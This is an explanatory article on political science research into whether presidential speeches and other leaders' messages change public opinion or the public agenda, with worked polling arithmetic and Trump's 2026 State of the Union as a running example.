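# Can Heads of Government Shift Public Attitudes to the Risks of New Technology?

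## How a leader's effect on public opinion is measured

Political scientists have studied for decades whether presidents and prime ministers can change public opinion. The question comes up whenever a new technology, such as embryonic stem cell research or artificial intelligence (AI), carries risks that most people cannot easily judge. Campaigners and advisers then urge the head of government (the person who leads the executive) to speak out and persuade the public. A speech may change people's minds, or it may change only what politicians and journalists spend their time on. Telling these effects apart takes care, because most changes a speech could plausibly cause are small compared with the ordinary noise in opinion polls.

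On February 24, 2026, President Donald Trump gave his annual State of the Union address to Congress. About 32.6 million people watched on television, about 31.6 million of them adults, according to Nielsen's *32.6 million watch 2026 State of the Union address* (2026). About 200 of the speech's 10,600 words concerned AI, according to Axios' *Trump goes quiet on AI in State of the Union address* (2026). Most of those words were about electricity. Trump said many Americans feared AI data centers would raise their electricity bills, and he announced a "ratepayer protection pledge" from the large technology companies, according to WHYY's *Trump said data centers should build their own power source* (2026).

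One way to measure the effect of those 200 words is to look for an opinion shift, which is a change in the share of people holding a view, as measured by the same question asked at two times. The question must be the same because different polls can give different results. In the days before the speech, CNN's poll had Trump's approval at 36 percent. Three days after it, RealClearPolling's *Has Operation Epic Fury Affected Trump's Approval Rating?* showed an average of 43.1 percent across many firms' polls. Comparing the two figures would show a seven-point jump that comes from using different polls.

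People may also come to care more about an issue without changing their view of it. Salience is how important people think an issue is. Researchers often track it with a question the polling company Gallup has asked for decades, about the most important problem facing the country. The answers are a rough guide, since mentions of electricity prices also rise when the prices do.

Researchers can also look at what people do, such as attending a meeting about a planned data center, writing to a senator or voting differently, and at what politicians do, whether or not public opinion has changed. Republican lawmakers welcomed the electricity plan immediately, as Davidson and Brugger (2026) reported the next morning in *Republicans welcome Trump action on data centers*. Agenda setting means influencing which issues the public, press or legislature attend to, rather than what they think about them.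 Researchers measure it by counting news stories, hearings and bills. Much of it happens among elites, the politicians, officials, journalists, and business and advocacy leaders whose statements reach the public.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

The most influential account of how public opinion changes comes from the American political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A message from a leader has to get past two hurdles. The person must receive it, which depends mostly on how closely they follow politics and how loud the message is. Then the person must accept it, which depends on whether it fits the values and party loyalties they already have. The chance of change is the product of the two:

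Pr(change) = Pr(reception) × Pr(acceptance, given reception)

Because the two terms multiply, a low value for either one keeps the result small. A message that runs against people's leanings may therefore move those who follow politics moderately the most. People who follow politics closely hear nearly everything, but they recognize and resist messages from the other side. People who ignore politics would put up little resistance, but they hear almost nothing. With assumed chances of hearing and accepting such a message, the chance of change might be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a close follower, 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for someone who pays no attention, and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for someone in between.

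In Zaller's Receive-Accept-Sample (RAS) model, people hold a mixture of considerations for and against an issue. When a pollster calls, they sample from that mixture, averaging whichever considerations come to mind first. A change of attitude is therefore a change in the balance of the mixture, and sudden conversions are rare. A speech can shift poll answers for a few days just by bringing one consideration to the front of people's minds, so researchers have to ask again some weeks later to find out whether any change lasted.

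Leaders seldom speak unopposed. In *Information, Values, and Opinion* (1991), Zaller had already extended the two-step model to a pair of opposing messages that grow louder or softer over time. His best case was the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed American liberals became more supportive of the war while the best-informed liberals turned against it. Two competing messages would produce these opposite shifts if the louder message, in favor of the war, reached both groups and the fainter one against it reached only the best-informed. Slow private reasoning would not easily produce them.

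The model has had mixed results elsewhere. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested it on the Canadian election of 1988, which the parties fought over a free trade agreement with the United States. They used interviews with 3,609 voters, about 80 on each of the campaign's 47 days. Reception worked roughly as Zaller expected, with 65 percent of the most politically aware third of voters knowing where the parties stood, against 30 percent of the least aware third. Acceptance did not work as he expected, because aware voters were no better than others at matching the agreement to their own values. Dobrzynska and Blais also reasonably objected that Zaller's predictions depend on how intense and how familiar a message is, and nobody has a firm rule for judging either, so a defender of the model can usually find a reading that fits the result.

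In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller kept the core of his model but conceded that he had overstated how much leaders can shape public opinion. Leaders often guess what voters will want and take that position first, so polls seem to show the public following the leader when the leader was following the public. He also took seriously a finding by another political scientist, Gabriel Lenz, that presidents and candidates can change their supporters' opinions on major issues, but that the supporters then give those new opinions little weight when they vote. Survey answers are therefore weak evidence about behavior.

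### What two polls can detect

Zaller's formula can be used to estimate how large an effect to expect. For example, a speech might reach 30 million of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States, which is close to the February audience, and persuade one viewer in ten. Reception is then 30/265, or 11.3 percent, and acceptance is 10 percent. Their product is 1.13 percent, so three million people change their minds and national opinion moves by about 1.1 points.

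*Trump's State of the Union left some viewers unconvinced*, by Edwards-Levy and Agiesta, reports that CNN's pollster asked the same viewers before and after the February address whether Trump's policies would move the country in the right direction. The share who thought so rose from 54 to 64 percent. It would be generous to conclude that the speech persuaded about one viewer in ten. The viewers were about 13 points more Republican than the public at large, they answered soon after the speech, and the question covered his policies as a whole.

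Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each cannot reliably detect a change of 1.1 points. When the share measured is near 50 percent, one such poll has a standard error, the typical size of the chance error, of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.58 points. The difference between two polls carries the chance error of both, so its standard error is √2 × 1.58, or 2.24 points. Multiplying by 1.96, the usual factor for 95 percent confidence, gives a margin of 4.4 points, which the measured difference must exceed to be statistically significant. The polls would detect a true change of exactly 4.4 points only about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the true change has to be about 6.3 points.

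Working backwards for a change of 1.1 points, with the same 80 percent chance of success, the number of people needed in each poll is

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.011² ≈ 32,000

where 0.84 is the factor for the 80 percent chance. In practice it is more. Pollsters weight their answers so that the sample matches the population, and weighting widens the margin. Statisticians call the increase the design effect, as Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls* explains. With an assumed design effect of 1.5, each poll would need nearly 49,000 people.

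Chance is not the only source of error in a poll. The real margin of error is often about double the reported one, according to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024), because some kinds of people are harder to reach and some answers are not candid. When the same firm asks the same question in the same way in two polls, much of this extra error is the same in both and cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other.

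A speech could shift opinion more than this arithmetic suggests, because people who never watched may still hear about it. If news coverage carried the message to half of all adults and it still persuaded one in ten, the shift would be 5 points, and two ordinary polls would have a somewhat better than even chance of detecting it. But one in ten is a doubtful guess for that wider audience, because they are less friendly to the leader than the people who chose to tune in, and they tend to hear the opposition's reply in the same news report.

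### When two movements cancel

Overall opinion can stay the same even when many people change their views. Many people form a view of an unfamiliar issue from a party cue, which is information about where a party or its leader stands. Zaller gives the example of the American budget deficit. In 2007, under the Republican George W. Bush, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem. By 2011, under the Democrat Barack Obama, Republicans were more likely to. The government ran a deficit in both years. The gap and its reversal were largest among the best-informed people, as the RAS model would predict.

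A cue that attracts one side can repel the other. Backlash is a movement of opinion away from the position a leader has taken. Suppose a president endorses strict safety rules for some technology, and support for the rules then changes like this:

| Group | Share of the public | Change in support (points) | Effect on the total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's party | 30% | +10 | +3.0 |
| Other party | 30% | −8 | −2.4 |
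| Everyone else | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Whole public | 100% | | +0.6 |

The total changes by only 0.6 points, while the gap between supporters of the different parties grows by 18 points, a widening known as polarization. A pollster would need about 109,000 people in each poll to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change in the total. The change in the gap is much easier to detect. With 300 supporters of each party in each poll of 1,000, the margin of error for a change in the gap is about 11 points, so a researcher who splits the sample by party would probably find a large effect even if the total shows no clear change. Surveys taken around the Clinton administration's 1997 global warming campaign found nearly this pattern.

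Splitting the sample by party increases the margin of error. The margin for a change within one party between two such polls is 8 points, so the 8-point fall in the other party is right at the limit of what they can detect. Smaller groups have even larger margins. Pew Research Center puts the margin at 8 points for a single estimate from 160 people, and comparing two such estimates over time would widen it.

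### Reactions to policy

Opinion can also move against a leader's policy because the leader has succeeded in enacting it. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to the device that switches the heating off once a room is warm enough. Let P* be the amount of a policy that the public wants and P the amount it has. Polls rarely measure P*. They ask whether the government is doing too little or too much, and the answer, R, depends on the difference:

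R = P* − P

A thermostatic response is the public's tendency to want less of a policy as government supplies more of it, and more as government supplies less. If the level of policy (P) rises while the public's preferred level (P*) stays the same, the public's relative preference for more policy (R) falls.

To test the idea, Wlezien used yearly American surveys from 1977 to 1991 to compute net support for more government spending, which is the percentage answering "too little" minus the percentage answering "too much". He then compared its yearly changes with changes in the inflation-adjusted budgets that Congress approved. Each 1 percent rise in the defense budget lowered net support for more defense spending by 2.7 points. For social programs taken together, the drop was 0.18 points, and for most single programs, such as education or health, he found no reliable response. He suggested that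 news about the defense budget reaches people, while news about the education budget mostly does not. The defense estimate rests on only 15 yearly observations, so its exact size is somewhat uncertain, though it held up when he dropped the years with the biggest increases.

Wlezien also found that fear of the Soviet Union raised the amount of defense people wanted. A 10-point rise in net dislike of the country went with a 6.6-point rise in net support for more spending that year. If a president caused that much alarm and used it to win a 5 percent budget increase, Wlezien estimates that the increase would lower net support by 13.5 points. Net support would then end up about 7 points lower than it would otherwise have been. A researcher with only the spending question would conclude that the president's campaign had backfired, even though the public had come to want more defense and had got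 it.

A fall in support for "more" regulation after a leader acts may be backlash against the leader or satisfaction with the action. Telling these apart requires a second question, about how much regulation people want in absolute terms or how serious they think the danger is. The thermostatic model also does not fit every issue. Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, apply it only to issues that divide the parties. Issues of cultural change follow long trends, and nonpartisan issues follow a different pattern.

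### What each kind of study can show

Before-and-after polls are the most common evidence. They are cheap, they can represent the whole public, and some run back for decades. But they are noisy, and other events between polls can also change opinion. For example, the United States began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, four days after Trump's State of the Union address. His average approval in RealClearPolling's figures was 43.1 percent on February 27 and 43.3 percent on March 9. The speech and the war may both have had no effect, or one may have raised his approval while the other lowered it, and comparing a poll from before both events with one from after can't show which. A longer series helps somewhat. AP-NORC's *Trump's overall approval rating is steady* (2026) reports 36 percent approval in early February and 37 percent in both May and June, which rules out a large and lasting change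 from either event. The political scientist George Edwards found from decades of such polls that presidential addresses rarely produce such a change.

Panels interview the same people more than once. Because they compare each person's answers over time, they need far fewer people than separate polls do. If 15 percent of respondents change their answer between interviews for any reason, a panel of about 9,700 people would be enough to detect a net shift of 1.1 points, compared with two polls of 32,000 people each. Panels also show who changed and in what order. American panels from the 1990s, for example, showed that some well-informed people changed their opinion on abortion to match their party, while others changed party to match their opinion. Researchers could not have distinguished these groups using a single poll.

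The CNN poll of February 2026 was a small panel. SSRS's *Viewers' reactions to the 2026 State of the Union address* (2026) describes 482 people who were recruited before the speech and represent only those who watched it. The ten-point rise is therefore good evidence that viewers responded, but it doesn't show how the speech affected anyone else. Panels have other weaknesses. People drop out, the ones who stay tend to care more about politics, and being asked about a subject in the first interview can make someone pay more attention to it before the second.

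In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to different messages. Half might read a passage from a prime minister's speech on AI risk and half a passage on something else, before all of them answer the same questions. Because only chance separates the groups, any difference in their answers beyond sampling error comes from the passage, and no other method isolates a cause as cleanly. But everyone in the first group receives the message, so in Zaller's terms the experiment measures acceptance and sets reception to 1. If only 11.3 percent of adults would have heard the speech, a 10-point effect in the experiment becomes 1.1 points nationally. Experiments also usually leave out the opposition's reply, and the effect may be gone in a week.

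Respondents may have met a leader's message before the experiment began, a problem that Druckman and Leeper (2012) call pretreatment in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*. If a president has been making an argument on television for months, a respondent will learn little from reading it once more, and the researcher may record no effect for an argument that has already persuaded people. The problem is smaller for a technology that leaders have hardly discussed. Experiments also find the largest effects on such topics, since people have few opinions to defend.

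A natural experiment is a real event that exposes some people or times to an influence and not others, which lets researchers estimate its effect. Suppose a polling firm is halfway through interviewing 2,000 people when a prime minister makes an unexpected announcement. The thousand people who answered before it form a comparison group for the thousand who answered after. The estimate reflects a real audience, real rebuttals, and how many people actually heard the announcement. The comparison holds only if the two groups would otherwise have given the same answers, and people who pick up on the first call differ from those who need five. Even if the groups match, the smallest change the firm could reliably detect is about 4.4 points. Leaders also tend to make unexpected announcements in a crisis, when the news itself would have moved opinion.

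## What happens to opinion after a presidential address

The best-known study of how presidential speeches affect public opinion is *On Deaf Ears* (2003), by George Edwards of Texas A&M University. Edwards focused mainly on Presidents Ronald Reagan (1981–1989) and Bill Clinton (1993–2001), and asked whether their speeches raised their approval ratings and whether they raised support for their policies. Both presidents were known as gifted communicators and easily won re-election, which made them hard cases for anyone skeptical that speeches change opinion, according to a summary of the book in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Clinton and Health Care* (2012).

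### Approval ratings

Edwards compared Gallup's presidential approval polls from before and after every televised presidential address between 1981 and 2001. He counted only statistically significant changes as real, which for two polls of about 1,000 people means changes of more than 4.4 points. In a passage quoted by Good Authority, a political science website, he concluded that such changes "rarely follow a televised presidential address". Most changes in approval were well within the margin of error, and many were losses.

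Gallup's figures for the annual State of the Union address fit this conclusion. *Does the State of the Union Affect Presidential Popularity?* lists presidents' approval before and after 22 of these addresses, from 1978 to 2003. Approval rose after nine of them, fell after 11 and stayed the same after two, and the average change was exactly zero. Gallup considered changes of 4 points or more large enough to be real, and there were six of these, three upward and three downward. Sampling error alone would produce two or three changes of that size, so opinion probably did move in a few of these cases, though not necessarily because of the speech. For example, George H. W. Bush's approval fell by 7 points in 1990, but the two polls were five weeks apart, and he had started at 80 percent, among the highest ratings Gallup had ever recorded.

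All three of the large rises were Clinton's. The largest came in January 1998, when his approval rose from 59 to 69 percent days after news broke of his alleged affair with a White House intern, Monica Lewinsky. Zaller examined that week's polls in *Monica Lewinsky's Contribution to Political Science*. Gallup interviewed people between six and nine on the evening of the address, and Clinton's approval was already 8 points higher than the day before. Many of those people had just heard that Hillary Clinton had defended her husband on television that morning. Zaller thought the poll might overstate the lasting gain, but most of the rise seems to have come before Clinton spoke.

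Edwards reports that Clinton's approval also rose by 10 points in Gallup's polls after his September 1993 speech on health care. When Good Authority plotted every firm's polls from the period, the trend line showed no increase after the speech. Relying on one firm's polls can therefore suggest an effect that did not occur, as well as hide a real one.

Later presidents have had a few large gains in approval. Barack Obama's approval rose from 59 to 67 percent around his first address to Congress in February 2009, five weeks into his presidency, according to Gallup's *President's Support Usually Unaffected by State of Union*. When he argued for health care reform before Congress that September, it rose from 51 to 53 percent. George W. Bush gained 6 points around his 2005 State of the Union address, but Iraq had held successful elections three days earlier.

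### Support for the president's policies

People can approve of a president without agreeing with him, so Edwards also looked at opinion on particular policies. One of Reagan's main causes was military aid for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and he gave three Oval Office addresses on the subject between March 1986 and February 1988. In February 1987, 31 percent of Americans supported the aid and 54 percent opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll*. A New York Times/CBS poll that July found 35 percent in favor and 51 percent against, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Urges Congress to Give Contras More Aid*. In January 1988, CBS found 30 percent in favor and 58 percent against, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Polls Indicate Many Dispute Reagan View*. Opposition exceeded support by at least 16 points in each poll,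 but the changes between polls mean little because the pollsters may have worded their questions differently.

Support did jump in some polls in July 1987, after Oliver North, a Marine officer, defended the Contras in televised congressional hearings. The Los Angeles Times found that most of that gain had disappeared by August. *The Potential for Presidential Leadership* (Edwards, 2020) quotes Reagan's explanation for his failure from his memoirs. He wrote that many Americans cared little about Central America, that a surprisingly large number didn't know where Nicaragua was, and that too few of those who did care would put pressure on Congress.

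Reagan also argued for higher defense spending. Support for it was "decidedly lower" when he left office than when he arrived, according to a passage from Edwards in The New Yorker (2012). Support rose for spending that Reagan opposed, on health care, welfare, education and environmental protection.

This is weaker evidence about the effect of speeches than it first appears. Edwards himself explains that a moderate public usually gets more conservative policy than it wants from Republican presidents and more liberal policy than it wants from Democratic ones. Opinion then moves against the president's policy, which is called a thermostatic response. Reagan raised the defense budget, so his speeches could have raised support for defense spending a little while the budget increases lowered it by much more.

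Clinton's campaign for health care reform is a cleaner test, because Congress never enacted his plan and the public had no new policy to react against. The administration wrote the plan itself, tested its messages extensively and appealed to the public, hoping voters would press Congress to pass it. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money, the plan became no more popular, and Clinton's aides decided they had communicated badly. George W. Bush later campaigned in much the same way for changes to Social Security, with the same result. Edwards points out that Obama's Affordable Care Act still lacked majority support six years after it passed.

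Edwards found only two cases in which public support for a president's initiative rose after a speech, Reagan's bombing of Libya and the Gulf War under George H. W. Bush. People often rally behind a president when the country goes to war, so the fighting probably raised support more than the speeches did.

In a review of *On Deaf Ears*, Tulis (2004) took Edwards to be arguing that presidential speech never changes public opinion. Edwards wrote in 2020 that presidents rarely move the public in their direction. His evidence can support only this weaker claim, since polls of ordinary size would miss a change of one or two points.

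In 2013, when Obama was about to ask for support for military action in Syria, Pew Research Center made a simpler check. *Can presidential speeches change minds?* compares polls from about a month before and a month after major addresses in which a president asked the public to back a specific measure before Congress. In October 1990, for example, George H. W. Bush defended a deal to reduce the budget deficit, and about a third of the public supported it both before and after he spoke. In 2006 George W. Bush asked for a law that would let unauthorized immigrants become citizens, and a month later support was almost unchanged at 56 percent.

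Pew had trouble finding the same question in two polls so close together, and some of its comparisons are rough. Before the 1990 speech, 3 percent of respondents in an ABC News/Washington Post poll were undecided about the deficit deal. Afterwards, in a survey by a different firm, 24 percent were undecided or didn't know. Comparisons like that could reveal a swing of 15 points but not one of 3. On Syria, Republican opinion did swing by more than 15 points, but it moved against Obama and did so before his address. Opposition to military action among Republicans rose from 40 to 70 percent within a week.

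### Popular presidents over several months

One speech is a weak test of whether a president can change opinion if opinion takes months to move. *What Moves Public Opinion?* (Page, Shapiro and Dempsey, 1987) uses 80 pairs of American polls in which the same firm asked the same policy question twice, on average about three months apart. The researchers coded television news from two months before the first poll until the second. For each relevant story, they recorded whose statement or action it covered, such as the president's, the other party's or an expert's, and scored how far that source favored the policy, from −2 (clearly against) to +2 (clearly in favor). They then estimated how strongly news from each type of source was associated with changes in support between the two polls.

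Support for a president's position rose more when he was popular. When at least half the public approved of him, each story scored +1 was associated with a 0.58-point rise in support. When fewer than half approved, the rise was 0.05 points. Page and colleagues concluded that a popular president who keeps returning to an issue can reasonably expect to move opinion by 5 or 10 points over several months. At 0.58 points per story, a 5-point gain would take about nine stories scored +1, or four or five in which the president was clearly in favor.

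The estimates are less certain than that conclusion suggests. The 0.58 figure has a standard error of about 0.37 and is based on only 35 pairs of polls, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 1.4 points. The figure for unpopular presidents has a standard error of about 1 point, so the data cannot establish that popular and unpopular presidents differ. Page and colleagues acknowledged that the effect for popular presidents was not statistically significant, but they still believed in it, partly because they had found the same difference between popular and unpopular presidents in an earlier study of newspapers.

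Public support rose after Ronald Reagan argued in 1981 for selling radar planes to Saudi Arabia, though Page and colleagues credit experts with some of the rise. Jimmy Carter failed to rally support for an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979, when his approval was 43 percent and falling. In some cases the president may have been following the public rather than leading it, a possibility that Zaller also raised.

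Other people on the news had larger effects than the president. Across all 80 pairs, one story in which an expert or a research study probably favored a policy was associated with a rise of about 3 points, roughly ten times the rise for a president. Commentary by journalists was associated with a rise of more than 4 points. Page and colleagues doubted that commentators were so persuasive on their own, and suspected that their remarks often reflected a consensus among elites that people were also hearing elsewhere. When a president had been promoting a policy in the two months before the first poll, support tended to fall between that poll and the second, probably because people were forgetting what they had heard.

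### Encouraging people to watch at random

Comparing polls cannot separate the effect of a speech from that of other news that week. *Rethinking Public Appeals* (Howell, Porter and Wood, 2020) reports four experiments, run during Donald Trump's first presidency, that were designed to do so. The researchers could not stop anyone from watching a presidential address, so they encouraged randomly chosen people to watch.

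*A new working paper might explain why teleprompter Trump comes off as "presidential"* (Vox, 2018) describes the first two experiments, which took place in early 2017. The day before Trump's inauguration, the researchers emailed participants in an online survey to tell them to expect questions after the event, and encouraged some of them to watch it. About an hour after the inauguration, they sent both groups the same 22 questions about Trump, along with some factual questions to check who had watched, such as which Supreme Court justice had sworn him in. For Trump's first speech to Congress the following month, they encouraged the comparison group to watch the Food Network, because they thought a prime-time address would be harder to avoid.

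Some people ignore such an email, and some in the comparison group watch the speech anyway, so the difference between the groups understates the effect of watching. The standard correction is to divide the difference in answers by the difference in viewing. Suppose 70 percent of the encouraged group and 30 percent of the other group watch, and the encouraged group's answers are 2 points more favorable on average. Then

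effect of watching = 2 / (0.70 − 0.30) = 5 points

for the people who watched because of the email.

The 22 questions formed what Howell and colleagues call a presidentialism scale, which measures whether people think the president represents the country's best interests, embodies its values and fulfills the duties of the office. People the researchers encouraged to watch rated Trump higher on this scale in all four experiments. The effects were large, and they later shrank but remained detectable every time. People who had the lowest opinion of Trump beforehand changed the most. Educated and well-informed viewers were the most likely to respond, according to a University of Chicago summary of the research.

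The researchers found no evidence that the addresses changed anyone's views on policy. The content of the speeches may hardly have mattered even for the presidentialism scale. In a further test, participants read a positive or negative article about the inauguration. Some articles included a picture of Trump either waving to packed stands or walking along an empty parade route. The pictures changed how people rated Trump, but the text did not.

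The higher ratings lasted about a week. More than four months after the inauguration, the researchers found no trace of them. The ceremony's effect may have worn off, or Trump's later behavior may have undone it, and the experiments cannot separate these explanations. Trump had also never held office before, so he perhaps had more to gain than most presidents from looking like one. The researchers said they could not tell how far their results applied beyond Trump until someone repeated the experiments with another president.

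### The case for influence

Rottinghaus (2010) argues in *The Provisional Pulpit* that presidents are not as weak as Edwards thinks, and that their influence depends on circumstances. His book compares successful attempts to lead opinion with failed ones. In his theory, a president's message is more likely to get through when fewer people are contradicting it.

Several of the cases fit this idea. In October 1983 Reagan defended the invasion of Grenada on television two days after it began, when opponents had had little time to organize. *Cable and the Partisan Polarization of the President's Audience* recounts a panel study by Rosenblatt (1998) that interviewed people before and after the speech and found that those who watched it moved toward approving of the invasion. Clinton's health care plan, by contrast, faced a long and well-funded opposition campaign. A study by Jerit (2008), which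 John Sides discusses in The Monkey Cage's *What Can Presidential Speeches Do?*, found that the plan's supporters gained more by answering their opponents' arguments than by presenting the reform in their own terms. Rottinghaus's condition is more likely to hold for a new technology, before the parties have taken sides on it, than for an old dispute like health care.

George W. Bush faced little organized opposition in the run-up to the Iraq war, yet by Edwards's account he made little headway with the public. In a discussion on PolicyEd, the political scientist Brandice Canes-Wrone disagrees and counts the early period as a success for Bush. A third reading, in Washington Monthly, is that support for the war did not rise before it began but split along party lines.

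Edwards's method can miss shifts in opinion that go in opposite directions. An analysis from the London School of Economics (2015) estimated that Bush's position on Iraq gained him the support of about 6 percent of Democrats and cost him about 4 percent of Republicans. Most of that movement would cancel in a poll of the whole public. In an experiment, researchers can find such shifts by looking separately at people with different starting views. Howell and colleagues did this for the presidentialism scale and found that the people who liked Trump least moved toward him, which is the opposite of backlash. But opposing shifts can also cancel in an experiment's overall average, so finding no change in the average view of a policy does not prove that nobody's view changed.

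Small effects are easy to miss in polls. After Obama endorsed same-sex marriage in 2012, some polls showed a little movement toward his position. The political scientists Ryan Enos and Lynn Vavreck replied that this could be random variation, and YouGov added that the polls may have lacked the statistical power to show whether it was. Experiments help because the two groups live through the same news, but they also need large samples. An experiment with 1,000 people in each group has the same margin of error as a comparison of two polls of 1,000, and the margin widens once the researchers correct for people who ignored the email.

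A further objection is that presidents change opinion over many years, by repeating broad themes. Mother Jones cites the belief that tax cuts are good for the economy, which Reagan may have strengthened even if he failed to win people over to particular policies. Edwards's partial answer is that support for tax cuts was, if anything, lower at the end of Reagan's two terms than at the beginning. But people can believe that tax cuts help the economy and still think taxes are now low enough. Nobody has tested this long-term effect experimentally. Researchers would have to keep some people from hearing a president for years, and encouraging people to watch one address doesn't test the same thing.

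The experiments deal well with the objection that polls count millions of people who never saw the speech. Howell and colleagues gave people a reason to watch and measured the effect on those who did, including many who would not otherwise have watched. Their policy views still did not change. One reason may be that participants already knew where Trump stood on most issues, a problem known as pretreatment.

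### Trump's addresses of 2025 and 2026

Trump's State of the Union address in February 2026 made a good impression on viewers in CNN's panel. Viewers often respond this way. In 2007 CBS found that the share of State of the Union viewers who felt George W. Bush shared their priorities rose from 38 to 53 percent during the speech, according to HuffPost, while his overall approval was slowly declining.

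The wider public barely reacted to the 2026 address. *Trump Ratings Steady Despite Strong State of the Union, Foreign Policy Moves*, published by the opinion website Issues & Insights, reports the site's monthly poll of 1,456 adults by the firm TIPP. Trump's approval was 40 percent, unchanged from the February poll, and his favorability went from 41 to 42 percent. Interviewing ran from February 24, the day of the speech, to February 27, so some people probably answered before he spoke. RealClearPolling's average was also flat.

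In the TIPP poll, Trump's approval rose after the speech from 77 to 80 percent among Republicans but fell from 34 to 27 percent among independents. If about a third of the sample were independents, the margin of error for a change among them would be nearly 6 points, and weighting would widen it, so the fall is on the edge of what the poll can detect. Part of it could also be a return to normal, because February may have been an unusually good month for Trump among independents. TIPP's 0-to-100 index, which combines approval, favorability and views of his leadership, was 39.3 among independents in December, 37.7 in January, 41.4 in February and 34.9 in March.

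Trump also gave a televised address in December 2025. TIPP's index for the whole public fell from 48.4 in December to 46.3 in January and 45.6 in February. Monthly figures cannot isolate the effect of one address, but these show no lasting rise after it.

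## Whether presidents set the agenda

According to PolicyEd, leaders cannot change people's views on issues that affect their daily lives, but they can change how much attention people pay to those issues. The evidence that leaders can influence attention is better than the evidence that speeches persuade, but the effects are small and usually brief. Presidents also often take up an issue because the public or the press is already worried about it.

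### What the public worries about

The standard test is Cohen's (1995) *Presidential Rhetoric and the Public Agenda*. Cohen compared how much attention each State of the Union address from 1953 to 1989 gave to different policy areas with the share of people who named those areas in Gallup's "most important problem" polls. He controlled for prior public concern and for actual conditions, since high unemployment, for example, gives both the president and the public a reason to talk about jobs.

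When presidents gave more attention to the economy, foreign policy or civil rights, more people named that area as the top problem. Presidents only had to mention the subject, not argue for a policy. Popular presidents had no more effect than unpopular ones. The effect lasted through the year on foreign policy but faded sooner on the economy and civil rights.

Most people name only one or two problems, so when one issue gains attention, another tends to lose it. Cohen called the president a gatekeeper who draws attention to some problems and away from others, according to *Cohen (1995) Presidential Rhetoric and the Public Agenda* (2007), a blog post of reading notes on the article. A typical address also divides attention among many issues. Gallup counted 27 with at least a paragraph each in one of Barack Obama's addresses.

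Cohen's results could still reflect presidents following public concern rather than leading it. If people start to worry about inflation in the autumn and the president talks about it in January, their concern may keep growing for reasons unrelated to the speech. In 1998 the political scientist Kim Quaile Hill repeated the study and allowed for influence in both directions. Hill found that the president and the public influenced each other on the economy and foreign policy, but that on civil rights only the president influenced the public. Cohen's 1997 book, *Presidential Responsiveness and Public Policy-Making*, also concludes that presidents choose issues the public already cares about, though they pay less attention to public opinion when working out the details of a policy.

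In *The President's Domestic Agenda, Divided Government, and the Relationship to the Public Agenda*, Cummins (2006) gauged the size of the effects by counting the sentences on crime, education, and health and social welfare in the addresses from 1954 to 2000. He compared the counts with "most important problem" polls taken just before each speech, just after it, and at the end of the year.

Fifteen extra sentences on education, a typical difference between addresses, were associated with a rise of about 2 points in the share of people naming education. Slightly more than 1 point of that rise remained at the end of the year. Ten extra sentences on health and social welfare were associated with a rise of 2.2 points, of which 1.7 remained. Cohen had found no effect for domestic policy as a whole, perhaps because he grouped these subjects together.

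The result for crime is less clear. Each sentence about crime was associated with a rise of 0.29 points just after the speech and 0.39 points at the end of the year. Cummins could distinguish only the later rise from zero, and he suggested that the effect builds up as Congress and the press respond to the speech. But both figures have a standard error of about 0.2, so they are too imprecise to show that the effect grew.

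The public influenced the president too. He gave education about ten more sentences when public concern about it was 2 points higher before the speech, and gave crime two more when concern was 7.5 points higher. Cummins found no reliable response on health and social welfare. These estimates all rest on 47 speeches, and education became a much more prominent issue in the 1990s, so a single long trend may account for part of the link between speeches and public concern in both directions.

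A 2-point rise in the share of people naming an issue is easier to detect than a 2-point rise in support for a policy. If 1 percent of people name an issue before a speech and 3 percent name it afterwards, the margin of error for the change between two polls of 1,000 people is about 1.2 points. For a policy on which opinion is evenly split, the margin is 4.4 points. Researchers may find effects on the agenda more often than effects on opinion partly because polls measure agenda effects more precisely.

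There is also some experimental evidence from Druckman and Holmes (2004), who showed some people excerpts from State of the Union addresses. When these people later rated the president's performance, they gave more weight to the issues he had raised than people who had not seen the excerpts did (described in Kernell and Rice, 2011, *Cable and the Partisan Polarization of the President's Audience*).

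### The press and Congress

Finding out who moved first on an issue requires more frequent data than one speech and a few polls a year. In *Who Influences Whom?*, Edwards and Wood (1999) tracked weekly attention to crime, education, health care, US–Soviet relations and the Arab-Israeli conflict. They counted the president's public statements, news coverage and activity in Congress, and looked at which tended to rise first.

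To test whether the president leads the press on health care, for example, a researcher predicts this week's coverage from the coverage of earlier weeks, then adds the president's earlier statements and checks whether the prediction improves:

coverage(t) = a + b₁ coverage(t−1) + b₂ coverage(t−2) + … + c₁ president(t−1) + c₂ president(t−2) + …

If the c terms are reliably different from zero, the president's statements help predict later coverage. The researcher then swaps the two series to test whether coverage helps predict what the president will talk about.

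Edwards and Wood found that most of the time the president was reacting, mainly to news coverage and world events. Influence ran both ways more often in domestic policy, where they thought a president had a real chance to focus attention on a major initiative. Their results for the press on three domestic issues are similar to what Cummins found for the public:

| Issue | President and public (Cummins) | President and press (Edwards and Wood) |
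|---|---|---|
| Health care | President influenced the public | President influenced the press |
| Education | Influence in both directions | Influence in both directions |
| Crime | Influence in both directions, with weak evidence for each | Press influenced the president |

The findings on foreign policy are harder to explain, because Cohen found the president's most lasting effect on the public there, while Edwards and Wood found that presidents mostly followed events. A long crisis could produce both results, with the president talking about it because it is in the news and the public continuing to worry because it hasn't ended. Cummins cites a 2001 study by Jeffrey Peake, who found that presidents have more influence over press and congressional attention to foreign issues that are less salient to begin with. Presidents may also have more influence over attention to a technology that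 few reporters cover.

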